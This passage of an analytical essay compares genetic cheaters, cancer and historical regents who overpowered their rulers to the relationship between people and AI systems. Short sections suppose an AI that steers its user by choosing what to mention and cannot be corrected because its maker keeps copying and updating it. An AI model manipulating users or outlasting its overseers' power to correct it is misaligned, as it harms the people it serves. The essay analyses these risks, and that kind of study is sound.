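For *m* = 0.9 the limit is about 0.44, so the driver can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by up to about 44 per cent. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, give an equivalent condition and credit it to the biologist Egbert Leigh. The limit is the same if the driver works only in males and harms only males. If it works only in males but reduces fertility in both sexes, the average share is 0.7 and the limit is about 29 per cent.

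A gene on any other chromosome gets into half of the offspring either way, so in this example it ends up in 35 offspring instead of 50. Its as-if goals favour the larger family, but the mouse has the smaller one, which the driver's as-if goals favour. The driver's control is as narrow as a parasite's, because it affects which sperm succeed but not how the mouse feeds or flees.

The *t* haplotype has not spread to all mice, because a mouse that inherits two copies usually dies or is sterile. Presgraves and colleagues put the share of carriers in a population at zero to about 30 per cent.

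### Genes that copy themselves

A *transposable element* is a piece of DNA that can move or copy itself to other places in the genome. Barbara McClintock discovered these elements in maize. According to *Positive Selection Targeted Primate Genes that Encode Transposable Element Repressors*, about 45 per cent of a typical mammal's genome derives from them. Most of those in mammals spread by copying themselves. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, an enzyme turns the RNA back into DNA, and the new DNA is inserted elsewhere in the genome.

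An element that copies itself to other chromosomes is more likely to be inherited. An element on one chromosome gets into half of an animal's offspring. With copies on two different chromosomes it gets into three-quarters of them, and with copies on three it gets into seven-eighths. Each new copy may land inside a working gene and break it, and *Host-transposable element coexistence* adds that insertions can cause larger rearrangements of the chromosomes. Like a driver, the element can spread even if it does some harm.

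Transposable elements can also spread fast. In *Spoink, a LTR retrotransposon, invaded D. melanogaster populations in the 1990s*, Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues (2024) compared fruit flies collected at different times over the past century. An element they named *Spoink*, which probably came from another group of fly species, spread through the world's populations between 1983 and 1993. In the fungus *Podospora*, a giant transposable element cheats in two ways, by moving around the genome and by carrying genes that kill spores without them.

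### The parliament of genes

Biologists call all of this cheating. Leigh compared an organism's genes to a parliament that can suppress a member who harms the rest in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971). He expected the great majority of genes to "combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage" (quoted in Veller's *Mendel's First Law*, 2022).

Suppression can evolve without any gene detecting the driver. Suppose a mutation on another chromosome disables the driver in the earlier example. A carrier of the mutation then has 100 offspring instead of 70 and passes the mutation to 50 of them instead of 35, so the mutation spreads. Thousands of genes outside the driver's small part of the genome would gain in the same way, so a suppressor could arise from any of them.

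Genes near the driver's position on the rival chromosome have more at stake, because the driver destroys the sperm that carry them. Veller asked whether suppressors would come mainly from these few genes or from the many on other chromosomes. He defined the strength of drive, *δ*, so that a fraction (1 + *δ*)/2 of a carrier's sperm and eggs contain the driver. In a simple case, where a species has *n* equally long chromosomes that never exchange pieces, suppressors are likelier to come from other chromosomes if

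*n* > 1 + 1/(2*δ*).

A driver that gets into 90 per cent of sperm but half of eggs has an average *δ* of 0.4, so three chromosomes are enough, and a mouse has 20 pairs. For a weak driver with a *δ* of 0.05, which gets into 52.5 per cent of gametes, more than 11 are needed. Veller concludes that the majority usually suppresses strong drivers, while a few genes close to the driver often suppress weak ones.

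### Scott and West's model

Drivers and transposable elements are common, yet biologists predict animal behaviour well by assuming that animals act as if to maximise their own reproduction. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) used mathematical models and simulations to test whether Leigh's idea could explain this.

They studied genes that spread by shifting some trait away from the value that suits the whole animal. For example, a gene on a male's X chromosome can spread by making him father mostly daughters, because daughters inherit his X and sons do not. Following Leigh, they call the genes that would gain from such a shift the *cabal* and all the others the *commonwealth*.

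The basic model has a large, randomly mating population. A distorting gene gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring and reduces their number, and both effects grow with the size of the distortion. A suppressor can arise on another chromosome. It blocks the distorter completely, acts only when the distorter is present, and reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fixed fraction. Scott and West expect this reduction to be small, since a cell needs few resources to silence a gene before any protein is made from it.

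Once every animal has the distorter, a rare suppressor multiplies each generation by

(1 − *c*<sub>sup</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>),

where *c*<sub>sup</sub> is the cost of suppression and *c*<sub>trait</sub> the cost of the distortion. If the distorter costs 30 per cent of offspring and the suppressor 5 per cent, the suppressor becomes about 36 per cent more common each generation, and so goes from one in a million to one in a thousand in about 23 generations. If the distorter costs only 3 per cent, the suppressor declines. A distorter can therefore persist if it does little harm, while one that does a lot of harm provokes its own suppression, and usually sooner.

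A distorter could in principle survive by staying weak, but selection tends to make it stronger. When nothing yet suppresses a distorter, a somewhat stronger version usually gets into more offspring and replaces it. This continues until the harm is large enough for a suppressor to spread.

Scott and West then let new distorters and suppressors keep arising across the whole genome. Averaged over a long time, the distortion is approximately

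*k* · *θ**ρ*<sub>D</sub> / ((1 − *θ*)*ρ*<sub>S</sub>),

where *k* is the distortion caused by one unsuppressed gene, *θ* is the cabal's share of the genome, and *ρ*<sub>D</sub> and *ρ*<sub>S</sub> are the rates at which any one gene produces distorters and suppressors. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is 0.04/0.96 of *k*, or about 4 per cent. Genome size drops out of the formula because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

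The sophistication of the distorters also made little difference when the cabal was small. In the simulations, any suppressor could stop a crude distorter, but a sophisticated one could be stopped only by a suppressor that had evolved specifically against it. The majority still won because it produced suppressors much faster than the cabal produced distorters. This is evidence against the second premise, since the better-equipped component lost to more numerous components with a common interest.

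The result depends on suppressors arising easily. If they arise ten times less often than distorters, the average distortion by the same 4 per cent cabal is about 42 per cent of *k*. Scott and West also leave out transposable elements and ordinary drivers such as the *t* haplotype, which can spread without shifting any trait. Leigh's reasoning covers those too, but observation is needed to tell whether other genes actually suppress them.

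### Suppressors in flies, and a mouse gene without one

The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has a gene on its X chromosome, *Dox*, that disrupts the development of sperm with a Y chromosome. Without suppression, it makes more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring female. A gene on another chromosome, *Nmy*, usually prevents this. *Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox*, but part of it was later duplicated back to front, so its RNA folds into a hairpin. The cell cuts the hairpin into short pieces that match *Dox* and guide the destruction of its RNA.

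Suppressed distorters are hard to find, as are suppressed sterility genes in plants. Scott and West cite crosses between fly species that separated distorters from their suppressors and produced offspring with skewed sex ratios. They also report that laboratory populations of flies with an active driver on the X chromosome evolved suppression.

In the preprint *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) measured how common suppressors are in one wild population. *Segregation Distorter*, or *SD*, is a driver in another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. It kills sperm carrying a certain repeated sequence. Most populations have it, but always on fewer than 10 per cent of chromosomes. Chang and colleagues crossed 90 strains from North Carolina with flies carrying a strong version of *SD*, which all of a male's offspring inherit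 if nothing suppresses it.

Two of the 90 strains probably lacked enough of the target sequence to be vulnerable. In 74 of the other 88, less than 90 per cent of the offspring inherited *SD*, which Chang and colleagues took as evidence of a suppressor. Their summary gives a lower count, 52 of 90, which is still more than half. One strong suppressor roughly doubled the fertility of males with *SD*, from an average of 104 offspring to 225.

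A shared interest among nearly all of a mouse's genes has evidently not been enough to suppress the *t* haplotype, which has existed for about two million years. Presgraves and colleagues say that no suppressor is known, though they cite one possible exception. Madgwick and Wolf suggest that some drivers last because of the stage at which they kill. In their models, drivers are hardest to suppress when the killing happens between sister cells halfway through meiosis, but they say current evidence cannot show whether ancient drivers work this way.

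### Traps for transposable elements

Many animals silence transposable elements with *piRNAs*, short pieces of RNA that guide proteins to matching sequences. The cell makes piRNAs from particular stretches of its genome that act as traps. As *Reconstructing the Invasion Route of the P-Element in Drosophila melanogaster* explains, biologists assume that a new element multiplies until one of its copies lands in a trap, which becomes more likely as the element spreads. The cell then makes piRNAs that match the element and silences every copy.

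In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations may fail to establish an effective piRNA-based host defense*, Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler (2024) put the *P*-element into three populations of a fly species that had never had it. Two populations soon developed a defence. In the third, the number of copies kept rising for more than 50 generations, even though some had landed in traps, so landing in a trap may not be enough to start the silencing.

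*Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, by Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), reports a similar experiment with *D. melanogaster*. Two populations again developed the defence. In a third, the number of copies levelled off lower without it, probably because shortened copies of the element had outcompeted the full ones. The shortened copies could not make their own enzyme but could use the enzyme that full copies made.

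People and other mammals also have proteins that bind to transposable elements and switch them off. *The evolutionary entanglement of flipons with zinc fingers and retroelements* describes how elements escape by losing the sequence that a protein recognises, sometimes through a single-letter change in their DNA. New proteins then evolve that recognise the altered element, so the rest of the genome can suppress these elements only as long as it keeps evolving new suppressors.

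### Cancer as cheating

A body's cells also share a common interest, and cancer begins when some of them stop serving it. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe five kinds of cooperation that a body needs from its cells: limits on division, controlled cell death, division of labour, sharing of resources, and upkeep of the surroundings. They argue that cancer cells cheat on all five.

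A cell that keeps dividing past the body's limits leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so selection inside the body favours it. If all its descendants also kept dividing, there would be more than a billion after 30 rounds, roughly a gram of tumour. Most such cells never get that far, because the body has several defences.

One of these, the protein p53, works inside the cell. It builds up when the cell's DNA is damaged, halts division while the cell makes repairs and, if the damage is too great, can trigger the cell's death. About half of human cancers have mutations in the gene for p53. *Active Human Transposable Elements* reports that p53 also directly inhibits L1, a selfish transposable element that still copies itself in people.

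Immune cells suppress cancer from outside the cell. Most cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and T cells kill those that display abnormal ones. A tumour cell can avoid this by displaying no fragments, but natural killer cells attack cells that display none. Reese (2020), reviewing Aktipis's book *The Cheating Cell*, lists the capabilities that the biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg identified in cancers. They include evading growth suppressors, resisting cell death and evading the immune system, each of which gets past one of the body's controls.

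Children inherit the defences against cancer that worked for their ancestors, but even a successful tumour dies with its patient, so the next tumour in another person has to evolve ways past those defences from scratch. Within one patient, the tumour can have the advantage. Its cells divide many times a year, and a drug that kills nearly all of them leaves the resistant ones to multiply, while the patient's own genes cannot change in response. The immune system partly makes up for this by producing T cells in enormous variety and multiplying those that recognise a target. About two in five Americans still develop cancer at some point, mostly at ages when selection for better defences is weak.

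### Why one fertilised egg matters

A skin cell has no descendants in the next generation, yet selection has shaped it to protect cells that do. Selection favours this because every cell in the body descends from one fertilised egg and carries nearly the same genes, so the genes in a skin cell spread through their copies in the sperm or eggs. A cell that displaces its neighbours in a healthy body replaces copies of its genes with identical copies, which does not help those genes spread.

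Mutations during life break this genetic identity, but starting each generation from a single cell restores it. If a mutation that makes cells cheat gets into a sperm or an egg, every cell of the offspring carries it and has no cooperative neighbours to exploit, so the offspring is likely to die young without passing it on. If bodies instead grew from a clump of the parent's cells, a cheating lineage could enter the clump and increase its share from one generation to the next. Some slime moulds do form bodies by gathering separate cells, and they have a recurring problem with lineages that put more than their share of cells into spores and leave others to build the stalk.

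Sperm are an exception to the rule that cells in one body share their genes. Meiosis gives each sperm only one copy of every chromosome, so two sperm from the same male can differ at any place where his two copies differ. The *t* haplotype exploits these differences between sperm.

### Cancers that outlive the body

A few cancers have outlived the animal they began in by spreading to others as living cells. One passes between dogs, mainly during mating, and all its tumours descend from the cells of one dog that lived thousands of years ago. Another passes between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other's faces. People first noticed it in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. Researchers have found a second such cancer in devils, which arose separately, and several more in clams, mussels and cockles.

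A transmissible cancer is closer to a parasite than to an ordinary tumour. Its cells need a living host, but they can live in any susceptible animal, so a host's death matters to the cancer's survival only if it comes before the cells have spread. Adaptations can therefore build up over thousands of years. The dog tumour has several times replaced its mitochondria with those of dogs it infected.

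Such cancers are rare, partly because the immune system normally destroys cells from another animal, as it does with a mismatched transplant. The devil tumour evades this response by reducing the proteins its cells display. The dog tumour does the same at first, but many dogs eventually clear it. Some devils have also recovered, and the species shows signs of evolving resistance. A host species can respond over generations, which a single patient cannot do, though devils may have had only a few dozen years to respond since the cancer appeared.

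### A pair has no parliament

When a person joined to one AI system disagrees with it, there is one component on each side, so the person has no majority. If the cabal is half of the genome and the two rates are equal, Scott and West's formula gives an average distortion equal to the full *k*, so the distorter always has its full effect. But the formula becomes unreliable for cabals that large, and the outcome then depends on details that hardly matter when the cabal is small, such as how sophisticated the distorters are.

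The person would also have to detect the cheating. *Nmy* silences *Dox* because their sequences match, p53 responds to damaged DNA, and T cells respond to abnormal proteins. An AI that steered its user by choosing what to mention might leave no comparable sign. The user's defences would also have to change as fast as the AI did, and a company can release a new version of an AI system every few months. The flies whose *P*-elements kept multiplying had a working system of traps, but it failed against an element that was new to them.

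Parties outside the pair could supply a majority. Other users, regulators and rival companies may lose from an AI that works against the person it is joined to, and they could expose it or press for its replacement. The company that trained the AI is best placed to detect a distortion, but it belongs to the cabal if the distortion earns it money.

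## Regents, chief ministers and palace mayors

A king and the official who governs in his name are also a pair, and an unequal one when the king is a child. The official knows more, plans further ahead and decides much of what the king hears. Both are people, so both have real goals, and historians can sometimes work out what each wanted. They also lived among nobles, bishops and rival families, who could side with one of them to form a majority, whereas a person alone with an AI system would have no third party to do this.

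Frankish kings and Japanese emperors kept the formal authority while the officials who served them held much of the real authority. The mayors of the palace governed for the kings of the Franks, whose realm covered most of modern France, Belgium and western Germany, until one of them took the throne in 751. The Fujiwara family governed for the emperors of Japan from the ninth century to the eleventh and never took the throne.

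### How the mayors took over the Frankish kingdom

The Merovingian family had supplied all the Frankish kings since Clovis I, who died in 511. The mayor of the palace was a senior officer of their court. Mayors supported the king in administration, diplomacy and war (Palmer 2024, *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Merovingian Worlds*). King Dagobert I died in 639 and left the kingdom to two sons, aged about nine and six. Both died in the mid-650s, and few of the kings who followed ruled for long as adults.

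A Merovingian king kept his followers by giving them land and by choosing who became a count or a bishop. A six-year-old king could do neither, so someone at court chose for him, often his mother or the mayor of the palace. People who wanted an estate learned to ask the mayor, and those who got one owed him a favour. If the king lived to grow up, he found the mayor's friends already in office.

Grimoald, a mayor from the family historians call the Pippinids, tried to go further in the 650s. According to the *Liber historiae Francorum*, a chronicle from 726 or 727, he cut the hair of a dead king's young son, sent the boy to Ireland and put his own son on the throne. Other Franks seized Grimoald and took him to the king in Paris, where he died in prison. His family recovered, and in 687 his nephew Pippin II won a battle that made him dominant across the whole realm.

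The kings could still act against the mayor's family. Childebert III, who reigned until 711, judged property disputes, and some of his surviving judgments go against Pippin's sons. The conflict test requires this kind of evidence, in which the king's court and the mayor's family were on opposite sides. But the cases concerned estates and tolls, and Pippin may have accepted the losses because a public quarrel with the king would have harmed him more. Palmer thinks the mayor was certainly the key figure after Childebert's death, and arguably earlier.

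Pippin II died in 714, and his heirs and rivals fought over his position. *The Succession* explains that nobody could arbitrate, since the mayors controlled the king and the bishops were deeply involved in the conflict. The winner would be whoever gathered the most armed followers. Pippin's opponents in the west took a 43-year-old man of royal descent out of a monastery and made him King Chilperic II. Charles Martel, Pippin's son by a second wife, responded by setting up his own king. Charles won, and when his king died, he accepted Chilperic as king.

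Neither side seems to have thought it could do without a Merovingian. According to World History Encyclopedia, the family kept the throne for more than a century after its power began to fade partly because the Franks would accept no other.

The next king, Theuderic IV, was about nine when he came to the throne in 721, and he spent most of his reign at an abbey near Paris. Charles led the armies, gave church land to his soldiers and put relatives into bishoprics. One nephew held Paris, Rouen and Bayeux at the same time. When Theuderic died in 737, Charles named no successor and governed without a king for the last four years of his life. Scribes dated documents by the years since Theuderic's death. This is a rare historical case close to a swap test, because Charles left the throne empty and the government went on in the same direction.

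The empty throne mattered more after Charles died in 741. His sons Carloman and Pippin the Short faced revolts, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king. In one of his charters, Childeric addresses Carloman as the man who had placed him on the throne. Carloman gave up his office in 747 and became a monk in Italy.

In 751 Pippin deposed Childeric, sent him to a monastery and became king. By the traditional account he first asked Pope Zachary whether a king without power should keep the title, and Zachary answered that the title should go to the man who had the power. The next pope, Stephen II, anointed Pippin in 754. Stephen wanted help against the Lombards, who were threatening Rome. Pippin marched into Italy and made the Lombard king promise to return the cities he had taken.

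### The king in the ox-cart

The best-known description of the late Merovingians comes from Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne*, a biography of Pippin's son. In Einhard's account, the king had nothing left to do but sit on the throne with his long hair and beard "and play the ruler". He received ambassadors and gave them answers that the mayor had suggested or even imposed. He owned one country estate with a few servants, and he travelled in an ox-cart driven by a ploughman. The mayor ran everything else at home and abroad.

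Einhard had good reason to write this. Charlemagne had looked after him as a boy, and he says in his preface that he would be ungrateful if he left his benefactor's deeds unpraised. Describing the old kings as useless also made the new dynasty look less like a family of usurpers. He was careless about the deposition too, saying that Childeric lost his throne by command of Pope Stephen, who became pope only afterwards, in 752.

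The sixteenth-century lawyer François Hotman suspected that Pippin and his sons had found clever men to exaggerate the idleness of the kings they replaced. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, takes up his suspicion. She argues that historians have wrongly treated Einhard, who wrote about seventy years after Pippin took the throne, as a reliable political commentator. She extends the criticism to the eighth-century annals that he and everyone after him relied on, and admits that she accepted their version herself until recently. She does not doubt that Pippin became king, but questions whether the pope had any part in it in 751.

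Brittain (2025), in *Rois fainéants* (French for "do-nothing kings"), adds that papal accounts from the 750s record no such approval. The omission is weak evidence because so few documents survive, but a pope who had decided who should be king of the Franks would probably have mentioned it.

Palmer is also sceptical of the label. In *The Rise of the Shadow Kings (613–751)*, a later chapter of the same book, he writes that these kings "allegedly" did nothing, and argues that the period was fairly stable, with less fighting inside the kingdom. He thinks later readers missed this because there were no "great" kings and the chronicles were dull. History Today's *The Merovingians* goes further and describes the dynasty as one of peace, diplomacy and bureaucracy. *墨洛温王朝中后期“王权虚无论”考议*, a Chinese article on whether the later Merovingians lacked power, finds gaps in both the old view and the revision.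 It concludes that the kings still had some visible power after the middle of the seventh century, but that a faulty system of inheritance kept undermining it.

That middle position fits the evidence best. Charles ruled without a king, and Childeric acknowledged in writing who had enthroned him, so the case for the mayors' control does not depend on Einhard. But Einhard is misleading about how much the royal title still mattered. If a Merovingian king had mattered as little as the man in the ox-cart, Carloman and Pippin would have had no reason to bring one back in 743.

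### The Fujiwara regents

The Fujiwara reached a similar position through marriage. Noble and imperial children in Japan at that time often grew up in the house of their mother's family, so a nobleman whose daughter married an emperor could bring up the next emperor in his own home.

Fujiwara no Yoshifusa was Japan's first regent from outside the imperial family. He governed for his daughter's son, who became Emperor Seiwa in 858 at the age of eight. Yoshifusa's adopted son Mototsune became regent for the next emperor, Yōzei, the son of Mototsune's sister. Chroniclers describe Yōzei as violent. In 884, when Yōzei was about fifteen, Mototsune removed him and put a 54-year-old prince on the throne.

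A regency for a child should end when the child grows up. Mototsune kept power past that point through a new office, the *kampaku*, whose holder advised an adult emperor and saw state papers before the emperor did. In 887 Emperor Uda issued an edict that described the position with an old Chinese title. Mototsune took the title to mean an honour without duties and stopped attending to state business for months, until Uda withdrew the edict, even though he was an adult with the formal right to word his own edicts.

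Uda's mother was an imperial princess, and when Mototsune died in 891 Uda appointed nobody to replace him. He promoted a scholar, Sugawara no Michizane, as a counterweight to the Fujiwara. Uda abdicated in 897, and four years later Mototsune's son persuaded the new emperor to send Michizane into exile.

The family was at its strongest under the regent Fujiwara no Michinaga. Four of his daughters married emperors or future emperors, and three of his grandsons became emperor. When Emperor Sanjō began to lose his sight, Michinaga pressed him to abdicate. Both men had a great deal at stake, but Sanjō gave way in 1016, and Michinaga's seven-year-old grandson succeeded him.

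Michinaga's son Yorimichi held the regency for about fifty years, but the daughters he and his brother married to Emperor Go-Reizei left no surviving heir. In 1068 the throne went to Go-Reizei's half-brother Go-Sanjō, whose mother was an imperial princess, Teishi. He was 33 and had been crown prince for more than twenty years without needing Yorimichi's goodwill. In 1069 he opened an office to check the title deeds of private estates, which were the main source of the great families' income.

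The thirteenth-century history *Gukanshō* reports that when the office asked Yorimichi for the deeds to his estates, he replied that people had given him the land and he had no papers. Go-Sanjō let him keep it. Jien, the monk who wrote the history, was himself a Fujiwara and may have changed the story to favour his ancestor. If it is roughly true, even an independent emperor had to be careful with the family.

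Go-Sanjō was Michinaga's great-grandson, because Teishi's mother was one of Michinaga's daughters. Descent from a regent was not enough to make an emperor serve the regent's family. The regents needed to have raised him, or at least to have his mother and grandfather on their side.

Go-Sanjō abdicated after about four years and died in 1073. His son Shirakawa abdicated in 1086 in favour of a small boy and then governed from retirement until 1129, during the reigns of three successive emperors. Like the Fujiwara, he ruled through a child as a senior relative, but he was on the father's side of the family rather than the mother's. The Fujiwara kept the title of regent until the nineteenth century, but for most of that time it brought them little power.

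### Why one family took the throne

A Fujiwara regent had little to gain by becoming emperor, because his grandson already was emperor and his family had the best offices and estates. The two families' fortunes were largely tied together, because if the imperial line lost its standing, marrying a daughter into it would no longer benefit a regent. The mayors had no comparable stake in the Merovingians. Late Merovingian kings do not seem to have married Pippinid daughters, so a mayor's grandchildren would never inherit the throne unless the mayor took it.

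The mayors also had an army. They led the Franks to war nearly every year, and their soldiers held land that the mayors had given them. The Fujiwara were courtiers who relied on other people's warriors. But this difference is not a sufficient explanation. From the late twelfth century, military governments under shoguns ruled Japan for most of seven hundred years, and they left the emperor on his throne even though they had enough soldiers to remove him.

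So the ruler's claim must matter too. Japanese emperors claimed descent from the sun goddess, a claim no general could acquire. The Merovingians had only custom behind them, though it was strong enough to defeat Grimoald in the 650s. A century later, bishops and then a pope anointed Pippin with holy oil. Whether or not the pope had approved the change of dynasty in 751, his anointing of Pippin in 754 gave the new family a claim that did not depend on Merovingian blood.

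The two courts differed in many ways, and historians cannot rerun either history with one feature changed. The Japanese shoguns still show that an armed servant with full real authority need not replace his ruler. A shogun could govern as he liked because the emperor had no means of interfering, so deposing the emperor would have given him a title but taken away his justification for ruling.

### Huo Guang and Louis XIV

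Other powerful ministers, or their families, lost everything when a ruler turned on them. Emperor Wu of China died in 87 BC and left the throne to his son, who was about seven. He had named four officials to assist the boy, which should have let them check one another. One soon died, and in 80 BC two others were implicated in a plot and died with their families. The fourth, Huo Guang, dominated the government for the rest of his life.

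The boy emperor died childless in 74 BC. Huo Guang chose a prince named Liu He to succeed him and deposed him after 27 days. A minister had no right to remove an emperor, so the order came from the empress dowager, Huo Guang's granddaughter, who was about fifteen. According to the official history, the *Book of Han*, the charges listed 1,127 acts of misconduct, or more than forty a day, and Liu He's followers shouted on their way to execution that they should have acted sooner. This suggests that they had considered removing Huo Guang, and that the charges may have been cover for a power struggle.

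Huo Guang's next choice, Emperor Xuan, was a great-grandson of Emperor Wu who had grown up outside the palace. Xuan was about seventeen and already married to Xu Pingjun, a woman of modest family. The court expected him to make Huo Guang's daughter his empress. Xuan issued an edict asking for help in finding an old sword he had owned when he was poor. His officials took the hint and proposed Xu as empress. Xuan had prevailed over his minister, but three years later Huo Guang's wife had the empress poisoned, and Huo Guang's daughter took her place.

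After Huo Guang died in 68 BC, Xuan began to move the family's sons-in-law out of their commands over the palace guards and frontier troops. He gave these posts to relatives of his murdered wife and of his father's mother. Huo Guang's son received a grander title but had no soldiers under him. According to the official history, by 66 BC the family was desperate enough to plot against the emperor. Xuan's government executed them and deposed the empress.

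Louis XIV became king of France in 1643 at the age of four. His mother was regent, and Cardinal Mazarin, an Italian by birth, ran the government as chief minister. During the civil wars of 1648 to 1653, nobles and judges twice forced Mazarin to leave the country, and each time the royal family brought him back. He depended on the crown's support far more than a Frankish mayor did, since he had no great French family or inherited army behind him. He died on 9 March 1661. The next day Louis, who was 22, told his ministers that he would now be his own chief minister and forbade them to sign anything without his orders.

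Nicolas Fouquet, the superintendent of finances, had the most reason to expect to succeed Mazarin. He had money, many clients and a fortified island off Brittany. He also held a legal office that entitled him to trial by judges who might have protected him. Louis first encouraged him to sell the office, then had musketeers arrest him in September 1661 and sent troops to secure the island. Fouquet spent the rest of his life in prison. Louis kept other men whom Mazarin had trained, including Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who knew far more about finance than the king did. Louis never appointed another chief minister, and he reigned until 1715.

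### What the ruler still held

Xuan and Louis were both in their early twenties when their ministers died, old enough to give orders and to plan. The emperors' youth accounts for much of the Fujiwara's success, since the family could replace an inconvenient emperor with a child. But youth alone can't explain the Frankish case. Theuderic IV lived to about 25 without governing, and Childeric was at least 23 when Pippin removed him.

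Control of soldiers better explains which rulers could take back power. Louis had musketeers who would arrest the richest man in France for him, and Xuan could still decide who commanded the guards, but Childeric had no soldiers to send. Go-Sanjō had no army, but neither did the regents, so an adult emperor who knew the law could make headway against them with an office of clerks.

Every one of these rulers had the right to dismiss his minister, but the right was useful only if other people would carry out the dismissal, which depended on who had appointed them. Xuan dismissed Huo Guang's relatives in stages, first replacing the commanders who would have defended them. Until he had done so, his power to correct the family was mostly formal. Frankish mayors had been filling posts with their own men for generations, so a Merovingian king who wanted to do what Xuan did would have had to begin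 among people who owed their land to the mayor.

Both Xuan and Louis also waited until the minister died. Huo Guang's knowledge of the court and authority over the army were personal, and his son inherited his name but neither of these. The Pippinids nearly lost power in 714 for the same reason, and they recovered because Charles was a good general. A minister's death gave a ruler an opening, but an AI system might never give one because its maker can copy and update it indefinitely.

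### The ministers whom chroniclers forget

People looking for examples of powerful ministers tend to find Pippin or Huo Guang. Chroniclers write about coups and executions, and say little about a regent who governed sensibly for nine years and then handed the seals to a grown king. Suppose that 200 ministers had a real chance to take a throne and 10 of them did. If chroniclers recorded all 10 but only 19 of the other 190, a reader would find 29 ministers and conclude that about a third of such ministers seize power, when in fact one in twenty did.

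Some loyal ministers did become famous. Chinese tradition admired the Duke of Zhou, who governed for a young king and then returned power to him, about a thousand years before Huo Guang. The *Book of Han* reports that Emperor Wu gave Huo Guang a painting of the duke carrying the boy. But the duke is remembered as a moral example, and ordinary loyal ministers have no common label like "usurper" that would help historians collect and count them, so nobody has a good estimate of how often capable servants take over.

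The winners also wrote the record of most of these conflicts. Einhard worked for the Carolingians, who had replaced the Merovingian kings they served, and historians loyal to the Han emperors described the plot used to justify killing Huo Guang's clan. A winning minister had reason to make the old king look feeble, and a winning king had reason to make the minister look treacherous. Both biases make the winner's action look necessary, so these histories are more reliable about who won than about what the loser wanted.

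### Why a ruler might choose a worse minister

Economists have approached the same problem by asking which minister a ruler would pick. In Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model of "dictators and their viziers", a ruler's enemies may try to win over his minister. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a competent minister is dangerous because he is good at judging which plots will succeed. A poor judge stays loyal because he can't tell a promising plot from a hopeless one, and he would be killed for joining a hopeless one.

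A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A plotter approaches the minister. With probability *p* the plot is strong and will succeed if the minister joins; otherwise it will fail. The minister judges correctly which kind it is with probability *q*. He receives *w* if he stays loyal, *R* if he joins a plot that succeeds, and nothing if he joins one that fails. When he judges a plot to be strong, he joins it if

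*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) > *w* / *R*.

The left side is the probability that the plot really is strong, given that the minister thinks so. Let 30 per cent of plots be strong (*p* = 0.3), and let a successful plot be worth twice as much to him as loyalty (*w* = 1, *R* = 2). If he judges correctly 60 per cent of the time, a plot that looks strong to him will succeed only about 39 per cent of the time, so he stays loyal. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, it will succeed about 79 per cent of the time, so he joins, and the ruler falls in 27 per cent of all plots. Ministers start to join plots that look strong once their accuracy passes 70 per cent. A ruler who cares mainly about survival should therefore avoid ministers who are better judges than that, even though they would also give him better advice about taxes and wars.

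Rulers whose enemies are weak can trust abler ministers. If only 5 per cent of plots are strong, the limit on a trustworthy minister's accuracy rises from 70 to 95 per cent. Better pay also raises the limit, to 87.5 per cent with *w* at 1.5 and *p* back at 0.3. But Egorov and Sonin point out that a minister has to believe that the ruler will still pay once the danger is over, and that the ruler has to survive the plot to punish a traitor.

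The support offered for this model is mostly illustration. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called it a "toy model", like the models of the atom in school physics. He wrote that such models are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts but suit the events of recent years well. Fitting chosen examples does not test the model, because incompetent ministers might have got their posts through family ties, flattery or bad judgment.

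Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja changed three assumptions. Their ruler can choose to have no minister, the threat comes from the minister himself, and a minister who seizes power becomes the ruler and faces the same choice. Gehlbach names the resulting types after historical rulers. Idi Amin of Uganda governed without a regular right-hand man, which the model predicts for incompetent rulers who would probably lose a contest for power. Stalin had Vyacheslav Molotov, who was neither too able nor too dull. Kemal Atatürk was very able himself, so he could rely for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and soldier who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as the exception.

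According to an abstract in *Models of Autocracy* (2026), a conference programme from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, another reason to fear able ministers is that they would be better at preventing coups once in power, so the throne is worth more to them. In Jack Paine's model in the same programme, a ruler who gives a rival the means to defend a promised concession also gives him the means to attack, so the ruler may prefer to face a revolt. Frankish kings or their guardians made this kind of concession whenever they let a mayor command the army.

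These models fit Louis XIV, who chose his ministers, better than Childeric, who had no choice. Einhard says that Pippin held his office almost by hereditary right. Louis's choices also suggest a way round the trade-off. He kept his mother, the royal princes and the great nobles off his inner council and used men like Colbert, a merchant's son, who were very competent but had no armies or provinces of their own. In the simplified model, such a minister gains less from a successful plot (a smaller *R*), so the ruler can trust him even if he is more skilled. Someone who prefers a less capable AI for fear of losing control to a better one is making the trade that Egorov and Sonin describe, and might first ask whether it would be enough to limit what the better one can gain or do.

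Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that economists who study a supervisor and a subordinate have always taken for granted which is which, but cannot do so in a dictatorship. In 721 the mayor of the palace, Charles Martel, was officially the king's servant, but he could choose the king, and when the king died he could decide to do without one.

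## Better-informed agents and the people they work for

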